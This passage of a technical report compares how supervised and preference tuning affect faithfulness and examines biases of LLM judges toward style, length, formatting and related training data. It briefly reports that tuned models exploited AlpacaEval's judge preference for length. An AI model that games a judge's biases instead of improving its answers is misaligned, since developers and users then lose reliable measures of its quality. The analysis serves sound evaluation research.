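| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

In the smallest model, DPO improved faithfulness while SFT barely changed it. Shorter answers don't seem to explain the gain, because the completeness mark also rose, from 2.54 to 2.66 out of 5. Both versions had a ROUGE score of 0.44 and a fluency mark of 3.91 from the judge, so comparing only wording and style would not have shown the improvement. At 3 and 7 billion parameters, DPO had no advantage over SFT in faithfulness. GPT-4o computed the faithfulness scores, and the team used the same kind of score to pick the best checkpoint, which may slightly inflate the scores of all the tuned models.

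The gain depended on how damaged the rejected answers were. The smallest model scored 0.77 when they contained false names and figures and one paraphrased sentence. When the paraphrasing covered at least half the text, it scored 0.71, lower than with SFT. Lakara and colleagues warn that uncontrolled damage can lead the model to learn the style of the preferred answers instead of their faithfulness. This would fit the result, since a heavily rewritten answer is easy to recognise by its style, but they tested the effect only on the smallest model.

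Chaduvula and colleagues changed both the pairs and the loss. They collected 45,000 preference pairs, some with deliberately corrupted answers, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer as factual or not. Where people or models had preferred a false answer to a factual one, they swapped the two. They then added a margin to the DPO loss. In the notation used earlier for DPO, it becomes

$$\text{loss}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)-\lambda\,\Delta h\,]\big)$$

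where $\Delta h$ is 1 if the preferred answer is factual and the rejected one isn't, and 0 otherwise. With $\beta=0.1$ and a gap of 5 between the two shifts, the ordinary DPO loss is 0.47. A margin of $\lambda=10$ raises it to 0.97, and the margin of 100 that the team used in its main tests raises it to 9.5. Training therefore continues to separate factual answers from false ones long after ordinary DPO would have slowed down.

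Their headline result is that the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B fell from 0.424 to 0.084. The rate is the share of answers that a judge scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The 0.424 is the rate for the instruction-tuned model before any of this training. Ordinary DPO on the same data lowered the rate to 0.302. The headline result is therefore a fivefold reduction from the instruction-tuned model, but a 3.6-fold reduction compared with DPO.

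Qwen3-8B was also unusual in improving with ordinary DPO, which raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models. The most informative results come from ordinary DPO on the corrected pairs, since there only the data changed:

| Model | Before | DPO, original pairs | DPO, corrected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.260 |
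| Gemma 2 9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.064 |

DPO on the original pairs raised the hallucination rate in all four models. With corrected pairs, the rate ended below where it had started in three models, and almost all of the increase disappeared in the fourth. The judge's average factuality score was less consistent. With the original pairs, it fell in Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B but rose slightly in the other two.

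GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so part of the improvement could come from learning to match its judgments. Results for Qwen2.5-14B were similar on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which don't need a judge. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 47.2% with ordinary DPO and rose to 58.5% with the full method. However, these tests all measure factuality. A model trained to prefer true statements might be more likely to correct a false document instead of reporting its contents, and Chaduvula and colleagues didn't test for that.

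### Choosing documents for the test

Preference tuning can raise or lower faithfulness, depending on the preference data and the test documents. The stage named on a model card therefore predicts very little about faithfulness. Correcting or rebuilding the preference pairs changed the result even when the algorithm stayed the same. Changing one claim in a document turned a nearly level score into a loss of 19.5 points for the smaller Tülu model and 27.4 points for the larger one.

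A reviewer therefore needs at least two kinds of document. Most should resemble those that users will supply, and the reviewer should count unsupported claims, missing points and inversions in the summaries separately. A smaller set should consist of matched pairs that differ in one claim, which is changed to something surprising in the second version. For the bus report, the second version could say that passenger numbers fell from 412 to 350 after the fare cut. A model that has learned to associate cheaper fares with more passengers might report a rise instead. Summaries of the original report wouldn't reveal this error, because passenger numbers do rise in that version.

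A small matched set can reveal a serious problem. If a model behaved like the 70B Tülu DPO checkpoint, 100 pairs would give a gap of about 31 points with a standard error of about 5. But 100 pairs would be too few to reliably distinguish a gap of 5.0 points from one of 11.3, the gaps for the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B.

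## What a judge model rewards

For several of the faithfulness scores above, a judge model checked one narrow point, such as whether a summary reported a known claim. Developers more often use a judge model to pick the better of two whole answers. That choice depends on how the judge balances accuracy against style, which can favour one stage of training over another.

### How to run a judge

A judge needs a task, one or more answers to assess and a grading scheme called a rubric, as *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) sets out. Comparing the SFT and DPO models' summaries of a set of reports would take five steps:

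1. Write the prompt, with the user's request, the rubric and a fixed form for the verdict, such as a single letter.
2. Decide whether to include the source report, a reference summary that someone has checked, or neither.
3. Ask for a separate mark for each summary, or show two summaries and ask for the better one, with or without the option of a tie.
4. If the judge compares pairs, run every pair twice, in both orders.
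5. Average the marks, or turn the choices into a win rate.

The order matters because judges sometimes change their choice when the summaries swap places. Suppose that over 100 reports the judge picks DPO's summary in both orders 55 times, SFT's in both orders 25 times, and whichever comes first in the other 20. DPO's win rate is 75% if its summary always comes first and 55% if it always comes second. Counting the 20 reversals as ties, each worth half a win, gives 65%.

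*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes how judging works in Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark. For each of 500 questions, the judge writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's answer with a baseline model's on a five-point scale, in both orders. A Bradley-Terry model converts the 1,000 judgments into a win rate over the baseline. AlpacaEval is simpler, using 805 requests and showing the judge the two models' answers in random order (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*). The judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better, and the average probability is the win rate. Neither benchmark gives the judge a verified reference answer.

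The choice of baseline can also affect the result. A judge may prefer model A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. A reviewer choosing between an SFT model and a DPO model should therefore have the judge compare the two models' answers directly, rather than comparing each with a third model's.

### Why preference tuning can suit the judge

Preference pairs often come from judge models. For the Olmo 3 Instruct models, Ettinger and colleagues had GPT-4.1 choose some of the pairs. They note that such judges tend to prefer longer answers and models learn this preference during tuning. Before filtering, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs. The team then limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data.

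One of their experiments shows how much the choice of preference pairs can matter. They tuned the same 7B SFT checkpoint on two sets of preference data, an older set from Olmo 2 and a new set with a newer GPT judge and answers from newer models. The new set raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 35.2 to 47.5 but lowered the average over the other eight benchmarks from 58.1 to 56.4. A team that looked only at AlpacaEval 2 would have thought the new data was much better. Both the judge and the answers had changed, so the judge's preferences may not explain the whole difference.

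*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges also favour models trained on data written by a model related to the judge. Its leakage score, which measures this favouritism, averaged 8.9% when the judge and the model that wrote the data came from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. It averaged 2.8% when they came from different series in the same family.

Human choices can introduce similar preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a dataset behind several popular reward models. When only one answer contained a list, that answer was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. They then tested models trained on this data, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, having more of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models'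 choices and at −0.12 with people's choices. The models had apparently exaggerated a modest pattern in the data.

A preference-tuned model and its judge may have learned from similar preference data, while a base model has had no such training. This is an inference, because developers of commercial judges rarely publish their training data.

### Judge scores and tests with known answers

Feuer and colleagues asked whether models that judges favour also do better on tests with known answers. They assembled SOS-Bench from 19 existing benchmarks, with 152,380 items on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. For the judge score they used Arena-Hard-Auto. These are results for versions of Llama 3 8B after SFT on three different datasets, and after DPO on top of each:

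| SFT data | Stage | Knowledge | Instructions | Safety | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| | DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| | DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| | DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

DPO raised the judge score and lowered the knowledge score in all three cases. The knowledge losses are small but exceed the 0.5-point margin of error on each score. The changes in instruction following are well within their margins of about 3.5 points. In the Magpie model, safety rose by five points, so the judge may have responded to a real improvement. Answers may also have become more helpful in ways the tests don't measure. But the judge score more than doubled while knowledge fell, and a reader who saw only the judge score would not know about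 the loss.

The judge also ranked the three SFT models differently than the tests did. The Tülu version came first on knowledge, instructions and safety, but the judge ranked it last. It ranked the Magpie version first, even though that version came last on instructions and safety.

Across a larger collection of models, Feuer and colleagues found that the size of the SFT dataset and the variety of its prompts best predicted the three test scores. These mattered more than how carefully developers had selected the examples, contrary to the LIMA paper's case for small, curated datasets. The judge score did not follow this pattern, so a team that used it to choose SFT data could pick a smaller or narrower dataset that does worse on the three tests.

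These results have limits. All the DPO runs used one preference dataset, and another preference-tuning method, ORPO, did better than DPO in the same experiment. SOS-Bench also has no category for faithfulness to a supplied source.

The paper's broader claim, that judge preferences don't correlate with such tests at all, goes further than its evidence. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, another collection of tests with known answers. HELM and LiveBench correlated at 0.94 with each other. With eight models, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be absent or quite strong.

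To find out what the judges rewarded, the team asked them for separate scores on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness, as well as an overall verdict. Across models and four judges, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts, because each judge gave all its scores in one response, and its overall preference for an answer may have raised that answer's style score.

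In a more direct test, GPT-4o mini judged several altered versions of answers from the Magpie model after DPO. Making the answers sarcastic cut the score by 96%, and compressing them as far as possible cut it by 63%, but changing one important fact in every answer cut it by only 13%. The comparison isn't quite even, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and a changed fact affects one statement. The judge also had no reference answer, so it may have missed the errors rather than given them little weight, but in either case a model that gets facts wrong would lose little of its score.

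### How strongly judges prefer formatting

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested formatting by itself. Five judges compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold text. There were 50 pairs, and each judge saw every pair in both orders. The style bias is

$$b_{\text{style}}=P(\text{chooses markdown})-P(\text{chooses prose})$$

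Ties count for neither side, so a judge that always called a tie would score 0 and one that always chose markdown would score +1. In 100 comparisons, a score of +0.40 could come from 70 choices of markdown and 30 of prose, or from 55 of markdown, 15 of prose and 30 ties.

Soumik calculated length bias in the same way, from 50 pairs in which one answer was a longer version of the other with little or no new information. A positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer. The last column comes from a smaller sample of 30 style pairs that people also judged.

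| Judge | Style bias | Length bias | Chose markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 53% |
| People | – | – | 57% |

Four of the five judges chose markdown much more often than people did, but the human figure of 57% comes from only two people, one of whom was Soumik. The two chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time, and they agreed with each other on 53% of the pairs, about what random choices would produce. The margin of error on the 57% is about 13 points, so the true figure could be as high as 70%. That is still far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%, but close to Llama's 73%. The tests date from April to June 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

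The bias depends on the topic. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, their scores fell to +0.25 and 0.00, and GPT-4o preferred prose, at −0.45. Each of these figures is based on only 20 verdicts. Headings and lists probably make a technical answer easier to use, so some of what the formula counts as bias may be good judgment.

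Length bias varied in both size and direction across the five judges. Three preferred longer, padded answers, while Claude slightly preferred shorter ones. But when the shorter answer was missing real content, all five chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

Soumik measured position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, by showing each judge the same answer twice. The bias was at most 0.04 for every judge, but a tie is the obvious verdict when the answers are identical. Judging each pair in both orders is still worthwhile, because order mattered more with real pairs of different answers. When disagreements between the two orders were recorded as ties, GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3% to 14%. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, also found that all nine judges in a pairwise test leaned towards the answer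 labelled A, even though the prompt warned against it.

Requiring a judge to pick the same answer in both orders also lowers accuracy when one answer is plainly better. On LLMBar, a test whose worse answers are superficially appealing, Soumik found that this requirement lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 11 points because some correct verdicts became ties.

### Correcting for length

A model's win rate can change a great deal without any change to the model itself. Dubois and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-4 to be either concise or as detailed as possible, then compared the results with its normal answers. On AlpacaEval, the concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% and the detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%.

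Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on request $x$ is

$$P(m\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(q_m-q_b+\phi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{d}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $q_m-q_b$ is the general advantage of the model over the baseline, and $\ell_m-\ell_b$ is the difference in length between their answers. Dividing by $d$, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so an extra paragraph counts for less when an answer is already much longer. The number $\phi$ measures how strongly the judge responds to length. The last term allows for requests that are harder for one model than for the other. The length-controlled win rate is the average probability over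 all the requests, calculated with the length term set to zero.

Suppose the general advantage is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.8, the last term is zero and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is $0.8\times 0.76=0.61$, so the predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(0.81)$, or 69%. Without the length term it is $\sigma(0.2)$, or 55%.

The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Before the correction, a DPO-tuned version of Mistral that submitted the best of 16 answers to each request had a win rate of 34.9%, while a 2023 version of GPT-4 had 15.8%. The Mistral answers were more than twice as long. After the correction, the two models were nearly equal, at 30.0% and 30.2%. The models that lost the most places in the ranking were open models preference-tuned with reinforcement learning.

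Length control doesn't correct for a judge's other biases. Dubois and colleagues note that correcting for a preference for lists or for the judge's own answers would require extra terms in the regression. Olmo 3's AlpacaEval 2 scores already include the length correction, so length alone can't explain the 12-point gain from the newer preference pairs. The correction can also remove deserved credit. If the DPO model's summary is longer because it covers all five points in the bus report, the regression may attribute part of its advantage to length.

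The regression also needs long and short answers from each model. If every DPO answer is longer than the baseline's, the data can't show how a shorter one would score. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this, and suggests prompting such a model for answers of different lengths.

### Matching style and narrowing the question

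Another remedy is to give all the answers the same style before judging, as Soumik recommends for comparisons between models. A script can remove headings, bullets and bold marks without changing the words, but a person or a language model has to rewrite the answers to remove differences in tone or confidence.

A rewrite can change the facts as well as the style. It might turn "45% of surveyed passengers" into "45% of passengers", or drop the unsupported congestion claim and make the answer look more faithful than it was. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote both answers in each test pair, so that any general effect of rewriting would apply to both. A reviewer should do the same and compare the claims before and after. It also helps to judge the original answers and report both win rates. If DPO beats SFT by 65% to 35% with the original layout and by 52% to 48% in plain text, most of its lead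 came from formatting.

Asking the judge to reason step by step reduces its style bias a little. In Soumik's tests, the bias fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models still showed a strong style preference.

A judge that agrees with people more often isn't necessarily less biased. A prompt that combined reasoning, a rubric and both answer orders raised Claude's agreement with human choices on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its style bias also rose slightly, to 0.73. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide its individual quirks, and found that one of its four judge models lacked the length bias of the others. A reviewer can test a judge's style bias with a few dozen answers in two formats. These should be as long as the real answers,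 because the result can depend on text length, as *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) notes.

A detailed rubric on its own seems to change little. Soumik's rubric had five criteria, including accuracy and completeness, and changed the judge's agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 points. The judge still gave one overall verdict, and the criteria had no fixed weights. Asking about each quality in a separate request avoids this and keeps a high mark for style from influencing the mark for accuracy. The reviewer then has to combine the marks, but can do so with a rule chosen in advance.

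To judge faithfulness, the model also needs the source, but it can still make mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises research in which fake references and rich formatting influenced both judge models and people. Splitting the summary into claims, as the faithfulness scoring procedure does, leaves much less formatting that could influence the judge.

### Why more judges may not help

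A vote among several judge models can cancel out their individual quirks only if the judges make different mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is close to checking a claim against a source. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct.

To measure how much the nine judges added, Kohli used a formula for the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

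$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. At the measured correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and three are equivalent to about 1.7. Adding more judges can't raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error rates but made independent errors, the majority would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some items are ambiguous, but even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes. In a separate test of pairwise preferences, the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge 95.5%.

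Judges from different companies were correlated almost as strongly as judges from the same company (0.39 versus 0.44 on average), and the judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports shared errors in newer models too. The study compared three judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, with two decision models, which are classifiers that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. For each decision model, it examined the 84 wrong verdicts the model was most confident about on tests that rate answers on a scale. The judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. Asking about one criterion at a time or using more expensive models didn't solve the problem,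 and no panel of judges clearly beat the best single judge. The human raters had instructions that the judges didn't receive, which may explain some of the shared errors.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports a better result. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it still beat every member. Finding the best single judge requires human labels, so a small panel is reasonable when a reviewer has none. Adding a new model family is likely to help more than adding another prompt for the same model, since errors in this panel had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

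A panel of judges is least useful for correcting a bias that most of its members share. The average style bias of Soumik's five judges is 0.53, and a majority vote among them would usually favour markdown. On formatting alone, GPT-4o would be a better choice than the panel. Comparing judges' verdicts with human labels can reveal their shared errors and allows a statistical correction.

### When a win rate is the right measure

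Despite these faults, judges can assess things that fixed rules can't, such as whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Many open-ended requests have no answer key, and asking people to read thousands of answers is slow and expensive.

Judges also predict people's overall rankings of models well. Dubois and colleagues compared length-controlled win rates with Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation was 0.98, up from 0.94 without the length correction. But those models varied widely in quality, and successive checkpoints of one model may be much closer. Judges are less reliable on single pairs of answers. With a simple prompt, Soumik's judges matched the human verdict (either answer or a tie) on 58% to 66% of 400 comparisons.

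Readers value style, and a clear layout can save them time. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, reward models' preference for lists differed from the human majority's in only about 15% of pairs, much less often than for jargon or vagueness. Votes on the French government's public site for comparing chatbots show similar tendencies. *compar:IA* (2026) argues that many of these tendencies reflect how people judge text rather than labelling errors. It also notes that some visitors may vote on length or layout without reading both answers carefully.

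A preference that judge models share with people can still cause problems once developers optimise for it. AlpacaEval's creators at first didn't correct for length because people in their data also preferred longer answers. Developers' models then exploited the judge's preference to an extent that the creators thought probably wouldn't have worked on people.

A win rate is the right measure when a team wants to know which answer users would choose. The prompts should resemble the ones those users write, and the judge's choices should have been checked against real users' choices. For example, a win rate suits a team choosing between two chat assistants for brainstorming, or between two summarisers that have already passed a separate test of faithfulness.

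A higher win rate isn't evidence that a model is more faithful or has more knowledge. DPO nearly doubled Olmo 3 7B Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score, from 21.8 to 43.3, but Zahraei and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B's faithfulness gap widened at the same stage of training. A win rate also doesn't measure how much better the winner's answers are. If two models' answers are equally accurate but one model's are always laid out slightly more neatly, a judge could pick that model every time, giving it a win rate of 100%.

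The plan for the bus summaries could use a win rate instead of the style mark to break ties. If the win rate decided the whole comparison, the DPO model could win on its layout despite being the least faithful of the three.

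## When rule-based and judge scores disagree

A judge and a fixed rule can rank the same models in opposite orders. When they do, the reviewer has to find out whether one score is wrong or the two measure different things. FinRegQA-EU, a study of EU financial regulation by Rakhmasari and colleagues, is a good example because it applied both kinds of score to several versions of one model.

### Four ways to train one model

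Rakhmasari and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on the same 359 pairs of answers. The four training methods were SFT, DPO, Dr. DPO and GRPO. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO meant to tolerate mislabelled pairs. In this study, GRPO stands for group robust preference optimization, which gives more weight to the kinds of example on which the model does worst. The abbreviation more often means group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method.

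The team tested every version on 100 questions kept out of training. The judge score is the average mark, out of 5, that three judges gave for accuracy, completeness, coherence and citation quality. Citation F1 combines the precision and recall of an answer's citations, measured against the regulator's official answer.

| Version | Judge score | Win rate over untuned | Citation F1 | Citations per answer | Words per answer |
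|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.959 | – | 0.245 | – | – |
| SFT | 2.281 | 68% | 0.181 | 5.11 | 299.7 |
| DPO | 2.085 | 49% | 0.229 | 1.59 | 236.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 2.074 | 50% | 0.223 | 1.93 | 222.5 |
| GRPO | 2.056 | 49% | 0.229 | 1.79 | 200.2 |

SFT comes first with the judges and last on citation F1. The untuned model comes last with the judges and first on F1.

One of the test questions shows how this happens. It asked whether Article 97(1)(b) of the EU's payment services directive, which requires strong customer authentication, applies when a credit line covers the payment. The official answer is yes, and it relies on Articles 97 and 4 (and an annex, left out here for simplicity). The GRPO version gave the right answer in 24 words and cited only Article 97. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/2, so

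$$F_1=\frac{2\times 1\times 0.5}{1+0.5}=0.67$$

The SFT version generated 415 words. It also cited Article 97, but added at least four provisions that the official answer doesn't use, so its precision is at most 0.2 and its F1 at most 0.29. Its answer included the claim that the article doesn't explicitly deal with credit lines and only a tentative conclusion that authentication should apply. The judges still gave it the higher mark for citation quality.

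Here the better answer got the higher rule-based score, but partly by luck. If the GRPO version had written "No" and cited the same article, its F1 would also have been 0.67.

### What the judges could and couldn't check

Compared with the untuned model, SFT gained 0.530 on coherence, 0.420 on citation quality, 0.313 on completeness and 0.023 on accuracy. Accuracy accounts for less than 2% of the total gain. DPO gained 0.026 on accuracy, so the judges rated SFT and DPO about equally accurate. Much of the disagreement between the judges and the rule disappears when the judges' scores are separated by quality.

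The citation score is harder to defend. The judges had the official answer but not the text of the laws. If an answer cited an article that the official answer didn't mention, a judge could only guess whether the article existed and supported the sentence. The rubric also favoured citations that gave the full number of the regulation and the article, but an invented citation can include these details too.

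The judges also agreed poorly with one another on citation quality. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between markers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On accuracy, the three pairs of judges reached 0.68 to 0.78. On citation quality, two pairs reached 0.345 and 0.413, and the judges from the Qwen and GLM families reached 0.014. The team measured this on answers from the larger models that supplied the training pairs, not on the test answers. Part of the disagreement is probably about strictness, because weighted kappa, which penalises a steady difference in level less heavily, was higher for the same two judges, at 0.239.

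Rakhmasari and colleagues conclude that the judges took a large number of citations as a sign that an answer was well grounded. This is plausible, but the SFT answers were also the longest, so either the citations or the length could have raised their scores. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* separated the two effects with a regression on about 12,000 pairs of scientific answers. After allowing for length and content, none of its four judges reliably favoured the answer with more citations. One was 12.8 percentage points less likely to choose an answer when its citation count was one standard deviation higher. All four favoured answers that spread their citations over more sources, by 5.2 to 7.5 points.

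The same study altered the reference lists of some answers to see what the judges would notice. Wrong publication years made a judge clearly less likely to choose an answer, while attaching links to the wrong papers lowered the preference by only 2 to 4 points. The judges could see how a reference looked, but they had no access to the cited papers and so couldn't check whether its link was correct.

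### How the training could have produced this

SFT trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, which came from two 70-billion-parameter models prompted to give a specific citation for every substantive claim. A much smaller model can probably learn to cite an article in every sentence more easily than it can learn which article is right. SFT also includes no examples of bad citations to avoid. The preference-tuned versions learned from rejected answers too, some of which cited the wrong law or an invented regulation, and they ended up citing much less.

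The team trained separate DPO versions, each on rejected answers with one kind of damage. The version trained only on swapped laws had the best citation F1, 0.251, and the one trained only on invented citations scored 0.230. A gap of 0.021 on 100 questions is too small to read much into, but there is no sign that invented citations made the most useful rejected answers.

The judge scores weren't independent of the training either, because the team had also used the three test judges to select the training pairs. It kept a pair only if all three judges scored the same answer higher and at least one did so by 1.5 points or more. It then used the overall judge score on a validation set to pick which checkpoint of each version to test. The final judge score therefore partly measures how well each version learned to produce answers that these judges score highly.

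The size of that effect is unknown. *Preference Leakage* reported leakage scores between 16% and 28% for two pairs of judges and close to zero for the third, when the judges had written the training answers themselves. In FinRegQA-EU, the judges selected answers that other models had written, which may create a weaker bias. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning, where a model gets far more feedback from its judge, and found that scores from some training judges kept rising while a separate judge's scores fell.

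### How far to trust the citation scores

The evidence that judges prefer SFT is statistically stronger than the evidence that its citation F1 is lower. A win rate of 68% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, so it is well above half. The published F1 averages have no confidence intervals, but if F1 varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04. DPO's average is 0.016 below the untuned model's, which would be well within the noise, and SFT's is 0.048 below DPO's, which would be less than two standard errors. But the difference in how often they cite, 5.11 against 1.59, is far too large to be noise.

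A low F1 also doesn't prove that the extra citations are invented, because the rule counts any citation missing from the official answer as wrong, even a real article that supports the sentence. Rakhmasari and colleagues describe most of SFT's additional citations as unsupported, but F1 alone can't establish that.

SFT may even have found more of the right provisions. If an answer has $c$ citations, the official answer has $g$, and $m$ appear in both, then

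$$F_1=\frac{2m}{c+g},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{F_1\,(c+g)}{2}$$

Suppose that official answers cite two provisions on average. Treating the averages as one typical answer gives $m=0.64$ for SFT and 0.41 for DPO. SFT would then have roughly 13% precision and 32% recall, compared with 26% and 21% for DPO. A lawyer who checks every citation anyway might prefer the version with higher recall, but someone who copies citations straight into a filing should prefer the one with higher precision. Publishing precision and recall next to F1 would help both.

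It is also unclear whether the untuned Llama was a base model or already instruction-tuned. Meta uses the name "Llama 3.2 3B" for the pretrained version, but the study's tables also drop "Instruct" from the names of the two larger models. If the starting model was a base model, some of the gain in coherence probably came from learning to answer the question and stop. If it was already instruction-tuned, the results show the effect of further training. Either way, the DPO version is an alternative to the SFT version, not a later stage of it.

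None of the versions is good enough to use. Their accuracy marks are all close to 1.6 out of 5, and the rubric defines a 2 as an answer with several substantive errors. If the plan had included a minimum accuracy mark, all of them would have failed it, whichever score decided the ranking.

### Correct answers that a rule marks wrong

In other studies the judge is right and the rule is wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examined ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE based on the longest sequence of words that the answer and the key share in the same order. Precision divides the length of that sequence by the length of the answer, recall divides it by the length of the key, and the score is their F1. Researchers often count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3. Applied to three of the study's examples, the formula gives these results:

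| Key | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Result at 0.3 | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | fail | yes |
| Relief | Elevation | 0 | fail | yes |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | pass | no |

The first answer contains the whole key, but only one of its twelve words is in the key, so its precision is 1/12. The second answers a question about what a topographic map shows, and both words are acceptable answers. Failures like the first, caused by length alone, were the most common.

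Three people then checked 200 answers that the study had selected to include many conflicts between ROUGE and a judge model. The judge's agreement score with the human verdicts was 0.723, against 0.142 for ROUGE. These figures show which score to believe when the two conflict, but they would understate ROUGE's accuracy on all answers because the sample contains so many conflicts.

The choice of score also changed which model ranked higher. On 3,610 questions from Google searches, with worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 28.1% and Mistral 7B 20.9% under ROUGE, but 29.2% and 35.8% under the judge. A similar reversal could easily occur between a base model that answers in full sentences and an SFT model that has learned to answer in one word.

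Exact match is stricter still. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang et al., 2025) compared automatic scores with human labels on 1,288 short answers about supplied passages. The average correlation with the human labels was 0.22 for exact match, 0.40 for an F1 based on shared words and 0.85 for the best of three judges. An answer of "93.5%" fails exact match if the key is "93.5". On DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, Mixtral 8x7B scored lower than the smaller Mistral 7B under exact match (0.1% against 1.6%) but higher under the best judge (60.6% against 40.9%).

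Overlap scores also work poorly on longer answers. In *PatRe* (2026), a patent examination benchmark, ROUGE-L barely correlated with the judge's scores, and the ratings of three human experts were closer to the judge's scores than to ROUGE-L. A judge may also detect small factual errors that overlap misses. *ListQA* (2026), which tests list answers, reports that its judge accepts "championship game" for "title game" and rejects a wrong year that ROUGE would credit.

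### Cases where overlap is the better guide

Conventional overlap measures can match human scores much better than judges do, as *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found for summaries of computer code. The judges' correlations with human scores barely reached 0.30, and some were negative.

*BenGER* (2026) found something similar in German legal reasoning. Three overlap measures correlated at about 0.7 with human grades on 45 solutions, which people graded without seeing the judge's scores. The judge gave solutions with high overlap less credit than people did. Some correlation is expected because the graders used the same reference solution as the overlap measures. But legal answers often need particular terms and provisions, which makes overlap more informative than it would be for a casual summary.

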